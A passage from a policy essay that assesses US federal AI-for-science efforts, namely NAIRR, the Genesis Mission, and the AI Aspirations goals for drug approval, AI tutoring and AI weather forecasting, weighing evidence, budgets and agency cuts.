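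That comes to $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought the operating organisation would need. The award covers management and coordination but not research or new machines, as Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains. The computing still has to come from donors and other public budgets, such as a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs that NSF announced in August 2026. Even if all of that programme's money went to NAIRR's users, it and the award together would be about 5% of the task force's $2.6 billion.

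The operations centre will also work with NSF programmes that improve and connect scientific datasets. This work may matter as much as the computing, because Hao and colleagues found evidence that scientists use AI where data are plentiful. But computing time does not replace the grants that pay researchers' salaries. GovExec reports that the NSF has terminated many grants since April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, a subject the pilot had also supported.

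The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR by statute to provide computing, curated data, access to AI models, training and places to test AI systems. Todd Young, a Republican Senate sponsor, presents it as a way to stay ahead of China. Cory Booker, a Democratic Senate sponsor, makes an argument similar to Prabhakar's own, saying the bill ensures that AI research "isn't shaped only by a small number of large companies".

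Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the bill, yet it has not passed. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024). Senators introduced a new version on 29 April 2026, and in June the House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to none. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

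Passing it would make NAIRR harder for a future president to abolish, but would not by itself fund the program, because Congress appropriates money separately.

### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's largest effort on AI for science is outside the National AI Research Resource. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order of 24 November 2025, required the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents would propose and evaluate experiments, and robotic laboratories would carry out some of them. The official aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

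Under the order, the Secretary of Energy draws up a list of at least 20 national challenges, and the president's science adviser reviews it and expands it with other agencies. They revise the list every year, partly to reflect the administration's priorities. The list began with 26 challenges and now has 33. The order also gives the science adviser "general leadership" of the mission, so Michael Kratsios has a more formal role in directing AI research than Prabhakar had when she held the post.

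Access to Genesis is more restricted than access to NAIRR. Participating federal agencies use the platform to work on the listed challenges. Outsiders can join through partnerships, fellowships or funded projects, and the order requires strict vetting of everyone who seeks access. Some of these restrictions are sensible for a system that may hold classified or commercially valuable data. But a researcher whose question is not on the list has a better chance with NAIRR, which lets applicants propose their own. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, says NAIRR will support Genesis by giving the wider research community access to computing and data.

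By October 2026 Genesis had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours so that planners can see where to expand it. A $293 million call for proposals in March drew over 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports October awards of $159 million for larger second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Most of this work has just begun, so it is too soon to judge the mission by its discoveries.

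Genesis's method closely resembles what Prabhakar asked for. It starts from public goals and works backwards, spends public money, and treats federal data as something the government must prepare and share. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs it, says a "huge amount of effort" is still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI. In January 2024, as IBM's head of research, he was one of the executives who welcomed the NAIRR pilot.

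The order's goals differ more from Prabhakar's. It names six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Biotechnology overlaps with her hopes for new medicines, but schools and weather forecasting are not among the six. Companies already have strong reasons to invest in semiconductors and manufacturing, so her argument that the market will not fund the necessary research is weaker there than in nuclear fusion, for example. The order's safeguards deal mainly with security, privacy and intellectual property, whereas she wants tests that would show a doctor or a teacher when to trust a model.

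Genesis also relies on corporate gifts, on a much larger scale. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. That is nearly as much as the task force wanted the public to spend on NAIRR over six years, although the value of donated services depends on how the donors price them. Federal agencies have committed at least twice as much as the companies.

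Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is still "limited by funding" and cannot succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. In early December the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

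In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis. The dispute matters for Prabhakar's argument because any money taken from the department's ordinary science would come from the research that produces the mission's data and trains its scientists.

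## AI for medicines, schools and weather forecasts

AI Aspirations was Prabhakar's attempt to show what AI for public missions would look like. OSTP ran the project with research officials from across the government and presented it at a conference in Washington on 13 June 2024. The project's website, *AI Aspirations*, and a summary from the White House (2024) list the same seven goals.

| Mission | Goal | Who presented it |
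|---|---|---|
| Health | New medicines for seemingly intractable diseases in months, not decades | Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) |
| Education | Individual learning that helps every teacher help every student | National Center for Special Education Research |
| Weather | Neighbourhood-level forecasts that give longer warning | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) |
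| Clean energy | Flexible, reliable electricity grids | Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy |
| Materials | Sustainable materials for semiconductors in years, not decades | OSTP |
| Transport | Projects in every region that save lives | Department of Transportation |
| Government services | Services that reach people when they need them and protect privacy | Office of Management and Budget |

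Federal research organisations also gave 11 demonstrations of work under way. Each of the seven speakers had to address what could go wrong.

Prabhakar told the conference that industry could not accomplish any of the seven goals alone. She gave three reasons, according to the speech text published by the White House. Many of the goals need deeper research than corporate product development, some need data from more than one company, and all need a deliberate focus on a public mission, "which is different than a market opportunity". Only the last reason applies to all seven, and it is nearly true by definition, since she chose the goals because they were public missions. The other two can be tested against evidence.

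The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, welcomed the conference as a change from talk about risk. But ITIF's *Policymakers Should Focus on Turning AI Aspirations Into Reality* (2024) called instead for a national plan, worked out with industry, to speed up AI adoption in each sector. Such a plan suits government chatbots, which companies can already supply, more than missions that need models nobody has trained yet.

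In December 2025, Prabhakar and Ramzanali developed three of the seven in their essay: medicines, schools and weather.

### Medicines

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted shapes accurately from amino acid sequences. David Baker's group at the University of Washington then worked in the other direction, training AI to propose a protein that might perform a chosen function. Prabhakar calls models like these, which learn from biological data, bio-design tools. They could also help someone make a biological weapon, so she wants research and rules to manage that risk.

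Bio-design tools produce promising molecules, but a molecule becomes a medicine only after clinical trials and approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To predict which molecules will be safe and effective in people, a model needs data on how earlier ones affected people. Drug companies own most of those data and rarely share them. Records of failed trials are especially useful, because a model cannot learn to recognise a dangerous drug from successes alone.

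Prabhakar described a way around this at Brookings in July 2024. Designing drugs faster, she said, "doesn't really move the needle that much" unless approval changes too. ARPA-H, a health research agency that Biden created, was preparing a programme in which the FDA might accept AI predictions as a route to faster approval, starting with predictions of whether a compound is toxic. This prospect was drawing companies into discussions, because they would gain from a model the FDA trusted, and only their data could make the model good enough.

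To support the case, she and Ramzanali point out that the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year and that thousands of rare diseases have no treatment. They conclude, without showing the calculation, that medicine is not on a path to treat disease comprehensively within the lifetimes of "your grandkids' grandkids". The approval figure is right. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) reports 55 approvals in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025.

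Whether the rest of the claim holds depends on how many new drugs treat diseases that have no treatment. If there are 5,000 such diseases and each new drug treats one of them, treating them all would take 100 years at 50 drugs a year. But many new drugs are for common diseases, or for ones that already have a treatment. The FDA reports that 23 of the 46 drugs it approved in 2025 had a rare-disease designation, and at 23 a year it would take about 217 years. The great-great-grandchildren of someone who is 40 today might live until about 150 years from now, so the claim fails at 50 drugs a year and holds at 23. The wait would be shorter if one drug treated several diseases, and longer if several drugs treated the same one. To finish in 25 years, the FDA would have to approve 200 drugs a year for diseases that have no treatment.

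The ARPA-H programme that best fits her description is CATALYST. HigherGov's *Computational ADME Tox AnaLYsis for Safer Therapeutics (CATALYST) Innovative Solutions Opening* (2024) dates the call for proposals to 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election. The Trump administration kept the programme and chose eight teams in September 2025. According to ARPA-H's *CATALYST program to fast-track safer medicines from lab to patients*, the teams can receive up to $125 million over four and a half years if they meet their milestones. Inductive Bio is modelling damage to the liver and heart. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center will grow cells from stored patient samples and use them to predict harm to the heart and nervous system, including in older patients. ARPA-H now presents CATALYST as part of the Genesis Mission.

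The aim set out in ARPA-H's *CATALYST* is for regulators to let a drug enter its first human trial based on computer predictions of its safety. Regulators do not yet make significant use of such predictions when they judge new drugs. Even if CATALYST succeeds, it will mainly replace animal tests, and the human trials that follow will still take years. ARPA-H says it is involving drug companies from the start, but none of its descriptions of the eight teams mentions the companies' records of failed trials. CATALYST's budget is also small, at about 6% of the $2 billion that ARPA-H gives as the average cost of bringing one drug to patients.

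In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft of *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which explains how a company can show that a model is credible for one particular use. This is close to Prabhakar's view that the test should fit the application. The document was still a draft in March 2026, when the FDA also published draft advice on validating alternatives to animal testing, including computer simulations.

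On 21 September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule removing wording that could suggest only animal tests count as evidence of safety before human trials. The rule does not change the standard of evidence, so a company may submit a computer prediction but still has to convince the reviewers. None of these steps creates the faster route to approval that Prabhakar described.

The first AI tool for drug development that the FDA (2025) formally qualified only scores images of liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a severe fatty liver disease, and a pathologist accepts or rejects each score. *US FDA qualifies first AI tool to help speed liver disease drug* (Pandey, 2025) cites industry experts who expect AI to cut the time and cost of developing drugs by at least half within three to five years. Halving a ten-year process would still leave it at five years, much longer than "months".

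It is also unclear who will lead the FDA's work on AI. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the agency's chief AI officer had both left by July. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

### Schools

AI tutors use the same kind of language model as commercial chatbots, so the technology already exists, but it is hard to get it to help the students who most need help. Prabhakar and Ramzanali name three obstacles: many schools cannot afford new tools, schools that can afford them struggle to tell which ones are safe and effective, and teachers without training find them a burden.

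They propose federal money for schools and a seal of approval for tools that meet strict requirements on safety, privacy and quality. Government would also publish analyses of which tools work, and in what circumstances. A seal would help a school superintendent who can otherwise rely only on vendors' claims. It would be hard to keep current, though, because a good school trial takes months and a company can replace the model behind its tutor in weeks.

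Small differences in design can change how an AI tutor affects learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but did 17% worse in a later exam without it. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers, largely removed the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

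Other trials are more encouraging. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, tested an AI tutor on 165 students in five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time after help from the AI and 61% after help from a human tutor alone. Human tutors checked every message the AI wrote, and Google was testing its own product.

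*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided students through English lessons with a chatbot. English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

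The best evidence from American schools concerns AI that helps human tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues gave a random subset of 900 tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among students of the lowest-rated tutors. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor a year.

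Prabhakar and Ramzanali call personal tutoring "perhaps the single most effective intervention" in schools. Small trials support them, but the effects shrink as programmes grow. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) combined 265 randomised trials. The effects in studies most like a large American programme were only a third to a half as big as the overall average. When Nashville's public schools expanded tutoring to thousands of students, reading scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average reader up two to four percentiles. Maths scores did not rise on average.

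AI could avoid one cause of this decline, the shortage of good tutors, but it does not make students turn up or keep working. None of these trials followed an AI tutor through a full year across an American school district, which is the kind of study a federal seal would need.

The Education Department told schools in July 2025 that they may spend existing federal grants on AI, including tutoring. That meets part of the request for funding, but it adds no money and doesn't help a school choose.

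### Weather

A traditional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how temperature, pressure, wind and moisture will change in each cell, a few minutes at a time. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state tends to lead to the next. Prabhakar and Ramzanali say AI can produce a 24-hour forecast in a second or two, compared with an hour or two for the physics-based method.

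They describe the training data as observations from satellites, balloons, ships and other sensors, but most leading AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather, which combine those observations with a physics-based model. The AI models also usually need a physics-based model to help estimate the starting conditions. AI forecasts take much less computing power to run, but they still rely on the older science.

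In December 2025 NOAA began running three AI-based global systems. The first, AIGFS, is adapted from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. NOAA says it produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing power its physics-based equivalent needs. The second runs many slightly different AI forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is, and the third combines those with physics-based forecasts. NOAA found that AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical storms better than the older model did, but their intensity less accurately. Its grid cells are about 28 kilometres across, too large for the neighbourhood-level forecasts that AI Aspirations promised.

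The weakness on intensity arises because a model trained to reduce its average error does best by hedging between possible outcomes, which smooths out the extremes. Rare events are a further problem. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed every strong hurricane from a model's training data and then tested the model on the strongest ones, which it badly underestimated. The model did much better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean, because it could learn from storms elsewhere. Prabhakar and Ramzanali are therefore right to ask for testing across a very wide range of conditions, and they acknowledge that a few big misses could destroy public trust.

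Their figures for the cost of bad weather should be adjusted for more than inflation. They write that in the 1980s the United States averaged 3.3 weather disasters a year that each caused at least $1 billion of damage, after adjusting for inflation, and that it had 27 in 2024. Those are NOAA's numbers. But the American economy is nearly three times as large as it was in the mid-1980s, and there is far more property in the way of storms. If property along a storm's path grew as fast as the economy, a storm that caused $400 million of damage then, in today's money, would cause over $1 billion now and be counted.

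Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) makes this criticism in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* and argues that the count cannot show a trend in the climate. NOAA itself attributed the rise to more exposed property, vulnerability and climate change together. The eightfold increase is therefore poor evidence that weather has become eight times as dangerous, but it is still a good reason to improve forecasts, because warnings are more useful when more people and buildings are at risk.

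### Cuts at the agencies

Prabhakar and Ramzanali argue that the Trump administration is dismantling the agencies that all three missions depend on. They write that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA and ARPA-H, has removed 20,000 employees, that the Education Department has lost half its staff, and that NOAA has lost as many as 1,300 people.

The figures are broadly right. In March 2025 the health department announced a plan to shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, about half through dismissals and half through people leaving. That month the Education Department said it would shrink from 4,133 employees to roughly 2,180. It had already cancelled about $900 million of contracts at its research institute, the obvious body to run the analyses of classroom tools that Prabhakar wants. The essay's example of a weather balloon that never launched is also realistic,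 because the National Weather Service suspended balloon launches at Omaha and Rapid City in March 2025 for lack of staff.

The administration says it is removing duplication and returning control of education to the states. The health department expected its cuts to save $1.8 billion a year and said they would not affect the FDA's drug reviewers or inspectors. In summer 2025 the weather service got permission to hire up to 450 people, which restored some of its lost capacity but suggests the cuts had gone too far.

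The administration can also point out that CATALYST's awards, the FDA's new rule and NOAA's AI models all came after the cuts began. They show that a smaller government can still finish projects, though much of the groundwork predates the cuts. Damage to data would take longer to appear, because gaps in today's observations or test scores weaken models that researchers train years from now.

### Would companies do it anyway?

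Private firms have achieved a great deal in all three fields. In medicine, Google built AlphaFold, and PathAI (2025) developed the liver biopsy tool. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for a fatal lung disease and to design the drug. Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that, in a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity improved slightly in those on the highest dose and fell in those on a placebo. The trial was small and short, but it shows that companies will test AI-designed drugs in patients without a new government programme.

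Public work still mattered at both ends of the process. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that publicly funded scientists had collected for decades, and FDA approval gave PathAI's tool much of its value. Policy also contributes to the large share of new drugs for rare diseases, because Congress gives companies that develop them tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales.

Prabhakar usually answers the objection by citing DARPA's work with Moderna. In a conversation that the White House published, she added that one of her programme managers had warned in 2012 of a pandemic, and that many people told the agency it was "nuts" to work on mRNA vaccines. This example applies less well to AI drug design, because investors already want to fund it.

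Data sharing is a better test. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies have begun to train a shared model of protein structures while keeping each company's data on its own computers. So competitors can cooperate without government when they all expect to gain. But that model is trained on laboratory data. Records of failed human trials are more sensitive, and only the FDA can offer faster approval in return for them.

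In education, companies need little help to build AI tutors, and Google even paid to test its own. There is a stronger case for using public money to pay for independent trials, since a vendor has little reason to publish a bad result, and to reach schools that cannot afford the product. Prabhakar's case here is more for government testing and buying tutors than for government inventing them.

Companies have done best in weather forecasting. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, against 360 for NOAA's main physics-based model. But Google's weather models learned from public records, many of them from the European weather centre, and every new forecast needs fresh observations that governments pay to collect. The work therefore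 depended on public science, though not only on American public science.
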